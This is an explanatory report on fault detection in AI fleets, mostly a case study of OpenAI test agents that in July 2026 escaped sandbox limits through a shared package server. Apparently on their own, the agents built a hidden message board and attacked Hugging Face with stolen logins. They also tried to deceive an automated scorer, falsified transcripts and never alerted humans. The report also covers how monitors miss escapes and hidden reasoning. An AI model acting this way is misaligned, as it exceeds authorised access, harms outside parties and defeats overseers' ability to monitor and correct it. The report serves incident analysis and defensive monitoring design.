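An individual fault and a shared fault can look like one problem when they happen at the same time. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes such a case in Rockset, a data service that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected documents. Programs crashed because they jumped to addresses that contained no code. The crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine, so OpenAI's engineers ruled out faulty hardware. They spent days examining individual crashes without making progress.

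The engineers made progress when they had ChatGPT write a script to classify every production crash from the previous year. The crashes fell into two groups. In one, the processor's record of its position in memory was off by eight bytes. These crashes all came from one region, had a clear start date and never happened on virtual machines that had been running for a long time. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and several can run on one physical machine.) The engineers traced them to one physical machine that computed wrongly, and blocked it from use. Those crashes stopped, although several weeks of stress tests on the machine never reproduced the fault.

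The rest came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. The program crashed only if a signal arrived during a gap of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds while it was handling an error. Signals arrived about every 10⁻² seconds, so each error had about a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a crash. An overloaded machine could produce 10⁴ errors per second, which gives one crash every 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours. Every machine with that library had the bug, but mainly the overloaded ones crashed. Comparing machines without accounting for load would have made a shared bug look like separate faults in individual machines.

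OpenAI also changed its software to reuse virtual machines instead of constantly creating new ones, because the crashes of one physical computer had been spread across many virtual machine names. An operator who often replaces copies of an agent has the same problem, because each new copy starts with a clean record. The operator should therefore log the physical machine as well as the copy.

### Chips that compute wrong answers

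The computer in that case had silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without an error signal. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls processor cores that occasionally do this "mercurial". A core is a unit of a processor that carries out instructions. The defect may affect only one part of the core, so a small change to a program can make that program much more or less reliable on the same hardware. A software update may therefore seem to cause a fault that was already in the chip.

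*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 that the industry expects. About 1,000 per million produce silent corruption. This second rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Meta (2025) also puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices.

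A defective chip may fail only intermittently. When Google added checks to thousands of training jobs, the median defective AI chip produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours (45 days) of checking, so a ten-minute test would almost always miss the defect.

These rates allow a rough estimate for a fleet of agents. Suppose 10,000 copies share 1,000 server groups of 32 chips each. If one chip in a thousand is defective, about 3% of the groups contain at least one defective chip, and roughly 300 copies depend on those groups at any moment. At the median rate, the whole fleet would get about two wrong results every three days. Some would not affect what a copy writes, but others might spoil an answer. The real number of errors could be lower because operators remove the defective chips they find, or higher because some chips fail far more often than the median.

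### Screening, removal and retesting

Google's records for one widely used server platform include how it found the faulty machines:

| How Google found the fault | Share of faulty machines |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine started work | 12% |
| Tests in spare moments or while the machine was out of service | 29% |
| Crash records and other warning signs | 49% |
| Checks inside important software services | 10% |

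Almost nine in ten faulty machines had already started work when Google found them. Mitra and colleagues describe a simple rule for finding faulty cores in crash records. A core is suspect if the machine's operating system crashes at least five times within 30 days, with at least 80% of the crashes on that core and at least three different functions running at the time. A software bug would tend to crash the same function on any core, while a hardware defect usually stays in one core and disrupts whatever runs there. If five crashes hit the cores of a 64-core processor at random, the chance that four or more would hit the same core is about 1 in 53,000.

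Google then tests the suspect cores intensively. More than 70% turned out to cause silent corruption, fewer than 10% seemed healthy, and the rest were undecided. This hit rate is much better than most of the detectors for agents achieve, partly because the rule compares cores that run the same mature software.

Meta tests its machines with two programs: Fleetscanner, which runs tests for minutes at a time during maintenance, and Ripple, which runs tests lasting a fraction of a second alongside normal work. According to Meta (2022), Ripple found 70% of the faults in 15 days, while Fleetscanner took about six months to find the same share. Only Fleetscanner found another 23%, and only Ripple found the remaining 7%. In 2022, Fleetscanner tested each machine about every 180 days, so a machine that developed a defect would go 90 days on average before its next long test. By 2025, Meta had shortened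 the interval to between 45 and 60 days.

A chip that passes a retest may still be faulty. Google takes defective chips out of service promptly and returns fewer than 10% to the manufacturers for detailed study. In 36% of those cases, the manufacturer could not make the chip fail. Some of these chips may have been healthy, but manufacturers often cannot run Google's full workload, and some defects appear only at a particular voltage or temperature. Another 29% failed tests they had passed at the factory, so they had got worse in use. When crash records point strongly to one machine, it makes sense to keep it out of service even if it passes every later test, because the copies running on it can easily move elsewhere.

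### Corruption during training

A faulty chip that serves answers harms only the copies that run on it, but one used in training can damage the weights that every copy of the finished model uses. Thousands of chips train one model in step and combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights should change, so a wrong gradient from one chip affects the weights on all of them.

Meta describes two common outcomes of a calculation error during training. In one, the result is not a valid number, and the invalid value spreads through later calculations until the whole cluster stops. In the other, the result is wrong but plausible, so training appears to continue normally and the error may go unnoticed for weeks or months. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the largest immediate error is not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates.

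Meta's engineers find the faulty chip by repeating short training runs on smaller and smaller groups of machines. If each run halves the group, ten runs are enough to find one bad machine among 1,024. They then remove it and resume training from a saved checkpoint. This works only if the fault reappears during the short runs. Another Meta method repeats randomly chosen training steps on spare machines and stops training if the results differ. It takes more computing but doesn't require reproducing an earlier fault.

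There is less evidence about how often corruption in training damages a finished model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes such events as relatively infrequent, but notes that even a single one could be serious. Researchers often have to inject artificial errors to study them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) is more realistic because it used machines that had failed a cloud company's own tests, but this limits it to faults that those tests could find.

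### Faults that stay out of the records

The overlap between the results of Meta's two testing programs can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Fleetscanner found 93% of the known faults, Ripple found 77%, and 70% were found by both. If the programs missed faults independently, the true total would be about 93 × 77 / 70, or 102 for every 100 known faults, and both would have missed about 2% of all faults.

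That is almost certainly too optimistic, because both programs run tests with known answers and can miss the same faults. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel, which looks for unusual patterns of software errors on particular cores, outperformed the testing methods by 41%. Several times at Google, tests found fewer and fewer new faults and seemed close to complete, until further tests uncovered many more. Mitra and colleagues therefore treat their counts of corrupting chips as a lower bound.

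Faults in the software that serves models are even harder to count. Anthropic does not usually publish this much technical detail, and did so in 2025 after users had complained for weeks. A fault that made answers slightly worse for everyone, or affected only a few users who didn't complain, would be much less likely to get a postmortem. Early accounts can also be incomplete. On September 9, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted a notice that listed the token-selection fault as resolved and named only Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3.

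## Case report: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of one model, each with its own task. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found each other through a server they all downloaded software from. No chip was faulty, and no outside attacker was giving the agents orders. OpenAI began to stop them 11 days after they set up the message board they used in the attack, and six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

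Most of what is known comes from two reports dated August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first signs in spring to the repairs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on what the agents did and wrote between July 7 and July 13. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

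### One package server for every sandbox

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. To prove success, an agent submits a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. The sandboxes got software packages from a shared internal server. Before July, many sandboxes used the same login, and the server did not hide one user's activity from another.

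Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents given such a task tended to look for a way to cheat, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 22%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussions. An operator could use both facts to decide which copies to watch before any of them misbehaves.

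OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the server as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

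### Warnings from May to July

Agents had started leaving each other notes during training. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file put a note on the package server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By May 26, some had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

OpenAI then had several chances to notice:

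| Date | What OpenAI could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the board, and agents on the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still do not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool reports agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace this to the test and the board, and let the run continue |
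| July 4–5 | The package server fails under the agents' activity | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, take the server offline and save its storage |
| July 6 | A rebuilt server starts without the old messages | Tests resume on July 7, and the board is back on July 8 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
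| July 19 | A security tool reports unusual use of the package server's accounts | OpenAI starts stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the first two rows. The June 27 alert is the more instructive because detection and identification both worked. The tool raised an alarm, and staff found the right test and the right channel, but they decided that the run did not need to stop. A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision. Network scanning may have looked normal in a hacking test, so this kind of alert needs a rule, written in advance, about which behaviour ends a run.

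After the outage, the responders treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. They removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restricted what agents could request. These repairs were sensible, but the people in charge still did not know about the message board, so nobody asked why so many separate agents had attacked the same server.

The message board came back about 19 hours after the first agent in METR's data started. Erasing the old messages had removed a shared memory, but OpenAI had trained the internal model while the earlier board existed, and the model had probably learned to look for one. The agent that started the busiest new board did not know that others had set one up five hours earlier. It noticed that agents were working in parallel and worked out that they could leave each other messages. Two agents later invented personal mailboxes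 independently, within about five hours of each other. Copies of one model can repeat each other's inventions without contact, so an operator who deletes a channel should expect the next batch of copies to look for another.

### How contact changed what the agents did

The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. In the simple model of spread from the section on compromise between agents, growth from one agent to 53 in three hours corresponds to each agent recruiting about 1.3 others per hour. OpenAI would then have had about 45 minutes, on average, to isolate each agent.

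Isolating the agents that wrote the messages would not have been enough, because the messages would have stayed on the server, and agents found the board by looking through it. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11. METR found that a later wave rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted conventions from the first wave. To close a channel like this, the operator has to remove the board and stop new copies from reaching any replacement.

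The conversation soon moved from individual tasks to joint projects. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer and did not correct their mistake in 70,000 messages. Voting among copies fails in the same way when the copies share an error.

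One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted, became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents also persuaded each other to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One hesitated because it still had a large budget left, but wrote "Sacrifice rational" after others pressed it to go ahead.

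The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of the company's servers to reveal internal files. The share of board users taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR also looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% of them joined, though some perhaps only briefly.

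Most of the agents joined for their own purposes. In an automated classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer, often because they hoped Hugging Face held its code or records of other test runs. Only 25 had a direct assignment or took a share of divided work, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). The board therefore contributed mainly by giving hundreds of agents the chance to use one agent's discovery.

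One agent also used its peers' behaviour as an excuse. It noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The 90% figure still does not measure how much of the behaviour was due to contact with peers, because METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board. Many of those agents were looking for a way to cheat before they found the board. A fair comparison would need similar agents with the same tasks and no board.

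Some of the agents' coordination methods resemble the protocols that engineers designed for unreliable machines. Agents told others when to stay off a shared resource, named an owner for it and allowed vetoes. This sometimes worked, but one agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures make it easier for healthy agents to expose one that lies, but also for misbehaving agents to trust each other's orders.

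Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on July 12, including all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process ended them. This was in effect an accidental test of removing the best-connected agents. Activity fell sharply but did not stop. About 23 hours later, according to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents downloaded source code from Hugging Face. By then, they could use the logins and tools that the coordinators had left behind.

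### Containment from July 19 to July 29

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents without naming the system's owner. The company had itself relied largely on AI to detect and analyse the attack. According to Fortune (2026), it first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. METR had a similar problem until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the hacking filters. An operator should therefore arrange in advance for access to a model that won't refuse to read the records of an attack.

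Activity on July 19 by agents built on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's coming Astra, finally led OpenAI to act. These agents were running in a separate evaluation when they found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and they used them to regain administrator access. The compromise had passed from one model to another through these stored files, without a message from any agent that was still running. Comparing copies within one fleet would not have revealed the connection.

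The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents took control of the machine running the package server and read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The five and a half hours gave these agents time to extend their access well beyond the test, though that might be a respectable response time for a human intruder.

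OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when, on July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response, a detail that Willison (2026) singles out as a favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies then found that OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account appeared in both investigations. OpenAI therefore identified its agents with the help of Hugging Face's records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that a week had passed since the break-in by then.

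The containment took ten days:

1. On July 19 and 20, OpenAI stopped the running tests and blocked new ones from starting.
2. On July 20, it shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 sections of the package server that they had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had made. It cut the sandboxes' outgoing connections and blocked their access to the package server, which it later removed from the sandbox system altogether. It also began to rebuild the affected computers and storage.
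3. By July 23, it had shut down the known work involving the internal model's family and locked away the weights.
4. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it.
5. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from that family, which it had missed because it received little traffic.

OpenAI had to isolate something larger at each step, because stopping the agents left their accounts in place, and removing the accounts left the same model available for other work. The late checkpoint also shows why monitoring cannot replace an inventory. Monitoring has few chances to detect a model that handles few requests, but a complete list of running models would have included the checkpoint from the start. OpenAI has since begun to build tools that stop whole classes of runs at once.

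Locking away the model limited the investigation, because neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could question it. Nobody could rerun the same agents without a message board to see how many would have attacked Hugging Face anyway. Keeping one copy in a completely disconnected environment might have made that experiment possible, although after this incident OpenAI had good reason to doubt whether its environments were disconnected.

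### Evidence that the agents had touched

METR relied mainly on a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. It reduced the copy of the board from 1.2 million entries to the 70,000 messages and files. About 7% of the transcripts were falsified in places.

OpenAI found much more of the relevant activity when it searched for agents that had used a shared channel than when it searched for known harmful acts. It began with about 285 transcripts that contained signs of known steps in the intrusion. When METR and OpenAI traced messages back to their authors, they found that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so quarantining only those agents would have left most of it untouched. OpenAI then searched for every agent in the test that had used the main board. With the larger set, METR could find a likely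 author for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for the three investigators to read in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, so it might share the agents' blind spots or, in the worst case, slant its analysis in their favor.

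GPT-5.6 Sol made some ordinary errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code and described it as harmless diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this description was deceptive. METR found no case of the model lying about the transcripts, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. Having another developer's model reread a sample would have been a useful check, although that model might have made some of the same errors.

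The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Such errors matter when investigators need the order of events to tell which agent had an idea and which one copied it. Software outside the agents' control could have recorded the times exactly.

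The agreed scope of METR's investigation also excluded the events in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes largely from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information, though METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR took no payment beyond the free credit. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgements in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

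### Would comparing the agents have helped?

Among the established users of the board, comparing agents with one another would have flagged the wrong ones. If 90% of a group were attacking and the similarities were the same as in the earlier BlindGuard example (0.9 and 0.1), the anomaly score would be −0.82 for the attackers and −0.18 for the others, so the system would cut off the agents that had stayed out of the attack. METR found one agent that refused to take part at all, after concluding that a peer's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. Such a detector would probably have ranked that agent among the most abnormal in the group.

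Comparing each agent with all the others in the test could have worked better. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would have been 3.5% of them, and the 53 agents that posted in the first three hours about 0.3%. The result depends on which agents the operator counts as peers, because attackers can be the majority among agents that behave similarly or exchange messages with each other.

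Even a wide comparison might have failed if it had used only the package server's records. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol sample the non-message entries in the relevant storage area, and estimates that over 90% of them came from attempts to cheat on hacking tasks and less than 5% looked like ordinary use. A monitor that used those records as its baseline would have classified cheating as normal. The server's purpose, supplying software packages, was a better baseline. An alarm triggered whenever an agent stored its own text there would have worked equally well however many agents did it.

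### Agents that objected, and why none told a person

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Any of them could have exposed the whole operation by telling a person. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the behaviour outside the group. It found three to six that considered doing so and none that tried. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. After finding a private key in some logs, one agent called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board.

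Objections sometimes stopped particular acts. One agent found it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means getting access by manipulating people, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had the same name on the board as the one that had found the Hugging Face logins. A different agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen credentials. An operator should therefore not treat a copy's ethical objection to one action as evidence that the copy is otherwise safe.

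The agents had no obvious way to reach a person, so this was not a fair test of reporting by peers. A reporting channel might have helped even if very few agents were willing to use it. If each of the 700 attackers independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 97%, and at 0.1% it would still be 50%. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so the real chances would be lower. But one report can be enough, whereas a vote needs a majority. Someone would also have to act on the report, and on June 27 the staff already knew about the board and let the run continue.

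### Misaligned agents or a leaky sandbox

People who study the incident disagree about how much to blame the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The technical report calls the case "an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from peers that drew them away from their goals.

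The strongest evidence for misalignment comes from training. OpenAI reviewed runs that had contributed to the internal model and found that cheating and unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour had been rewarded. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program it could not see broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received full credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also stresses that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

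This makes "outlier" a doubtful description. Agents built message boards in May, June and July, in both training and tests, and METR notes reports that other companies' agents built similar ones. Impossible tasks, long runs and the presence of other copies are also common in any large fleet.

Others see the incident mainly as a security failure. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, stresses that the system's design let the agents reach the internet through a service they were allowed to use. On this view, the shared login, the lack of separation between users and the decision to continue after June 27 explain most of what happened. Any capable program pushed to find a solution might have taken the same path, and a sandbox with no network connection would have stopped it whatever its aims. The agents' deception also partly fits this view, because it was aimed mostly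 at the automated scorer and rarely at people.

In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the system prompt and software used in OpenAI's public products. Copies with the same weights can therefore be much safer in one setting than in another, so an operator should not assume that a model that has behaved well with customers will also behave well in internal tests.

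The repairs of early July are the closest thing to an experiment on whether the agents or the security were to blame. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, and agents with the same kinds of tasks and the same training found new ones within days. This supports blaming the agents, since fixing the server did not change what they were trying to do, but the sandboxes still shared a server, so security could also be to blame. OpenAI finally removed that server in July, but it also shut down the model within days, so nobody knows whether removing the server would have been enough.

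## Monitoring thousands of running copies

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators had to work out which agent had written which message. According to OpenAI, the agents had rebuilt their message board with requests that needed no login, so the package server did not link messages to their authors. To catch a bad copy during a run, an operator has to know from the start which copy is doing what. The operator also needs monitors, because the copies write far more than staff can read.

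### Identities, credentials and logs

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own ID, so that an investigator could find out whom to contact about a harmful instance. That year they also proposed combining such IDs with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

Adoption of agent IDs has been slow. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe an agent ID as a lasting credential that is sent with an agent's requests and that the receiving system can verify cryptographically. They recommend these IDs for critical infrastructure, such as water utilities, partly because almost no records of agent activity exist there. They also want governments to negotiate common standards before incompatible commercial ones take hold.

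An ID of this kind would have helped little in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents reached outside services with other people's logins and through relays such as a website that takes screenshots, and those requests would have carried no ID. The scheme works only where the receiving system refuses or inspects traffic without an ID.

Within its own systems, an operator can insist on IDs. The software around the model should attach the following details to every action:

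| Detail | What the operator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The copy's identifier | Which copy acted |
| The copy that started it, if any | Which other copies may have inherited a fault |
| The task and who requested it | Whether the action has anything to do with the job |
| The credential it used | Whether it acted under its own name |
| Model version, system prompt and physical machine | Which groups to compare when a fault affects only some copies |
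| The time, from a clock outside the copy's control | Which copy had an idea and which ones took it up |

Each copy also needs its own credential that works only for its task and expires when the task ends. If 10,000 copies share a login, the operator can't cut off one without cutting off all of them. Long-lived credentials cause a similar problem. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the rebuilt package server issued anonymous access tokens on July 9 that were valid for a year, far longer than any of the tests.

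Logs need to be stored where the copies cannot write to them. In July, some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. They exploited the step that summarises an overlong context, ran malicious code in the scorer's environment, and printed text meant to mislead the scorer. OpenAI found no case where these attempts changed the logs its graders and monitors read. But METR found falsified passages in some transcripts, so investigators should check how each record was produced before relying on it.

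### What a monitor reads

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor should detect. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the usual approach is to have one advanced model review another model's actions and the reasoning that model writes while planning them.

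A copy's reasoning can reveal cheating that its actions alone don't. If a copy deletes a test file, the action log shows a valid command from a copy with permission to run it. But if the copy has just written that the file is the only thing keeping its score down, a monitor that reads the reasoning can recognise the cheating before the file is gone. The agents in July were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to find.

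Some monitors check an action before it runs. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines tool calls that need special permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In most monitoring inside AI companies, however, a model reads transcripts of finished work and flags suspicious ones for people to judge. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which IT Brief UK described in spring 2026, works this way. Monitoring after the fact cannot prevent the first harmful act, but it costs less and does not slow the agents down.

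A monitor that checks one action at a time can also miss a problem that builds up over a long run. OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, then paused access because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

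It is hard to know how much any of these monitors miss. OpenAI said in IT Brief UK that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. OpenAI and Anthropic instead test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. A monitor that catches all of these may still miss a kind of attack that the test writers didn't think of.

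Models may not behave typically in tests either. Anthropic audits its models before release with an investigator that can inspect the model's internal activity and a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts a score of 6 or more for the model treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how treating a situation as a test changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, an operator cannot tell whether a model that does well in the audit is likely to behave well in real work.

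### Reasoning that monitors cannot rely on

A monitor that reads reasoning depends on the model writing its reasoning down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable have been weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

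Recent models are also better at keeping a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not measure how often models would do this without being told to. An attack that takes days and many steps would probably still leave traces in the reasoning, but a short one might leave none.

A monitor that reads only actions can miss escapes. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while such a monitor was running. In the most weakly protected version, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. According to 凤凰网, the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.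 Better sandboxes therefore help monitors too, because a copy has to do something more conspicuous to escape.

Written reasoning can also be misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of that test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that trusted the reasoning might classify such an attack as an honest mistake, so monitors should check the stated grounds against the log.

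### OpenAI's programme after August 2026

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but none on the evaluations where the attack began. The company now aims to monitor the reasoning in every workload where a model has tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring of OpenAI's Astra models, which might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, whenever they use tools.

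The system works in stages:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. If a classifier finds something worrying, it passes the case to automated investigators, which become more thorough and more expensive at each level. They examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
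3. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from the moment it surfaces the activity.
4. If a copy has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The stages are meant to keep costs and false alarms down. Suppose 10,000 copies each write 100,000 tokens a day, a billion in total. A classifier that wrongly flagged one token in a million would send about 1,000 cases a day to the investigators. If they correctly dismissed 99% of these, staff would get about ten false alarms a day. But later stages examine only what the first one passes on. If the classifiers catch 90% of harmful runs and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the system catches 81%.

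OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, though the share varies a lot between workloads. For a fleet of 10,000 copies, that is about as much computing as running another 2,000 copies.

The fourth step may be the most important change. Under the new rule, if the system had rated the June 27 alert as severe, the staff who let the run continue would have had to show that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

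The targets allow up to an hour between the monitor flagging the activity and the pause. In July, an hour would have been too slow for isolating agents one at a time, because OpenAI had about 45 minutes for each under the simple model of spread. But pausing the whole evaluation stops all of its copies at once.

OpenAI states that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first obtained internal files from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. If OpenAI counts that as the breach, the page would have come at least five hours before an agent posted to the board the 14 Hugging Face logins that the other agents later used. If OpenAI instead counts the first command an agent ran on those servers, almost 12 hours after the files were obtained, the page might have come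 after the logins were posted.

The statement is a retrospective estimate by the company responsible, so it deserves some caution. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour when it reviewed past runs. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing it on the case it had learned from. OpenAI also does not say how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged. That number matters because legitimate work in a hacking test can look much like an attack, and staff who get many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

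### Harm divided among several copies

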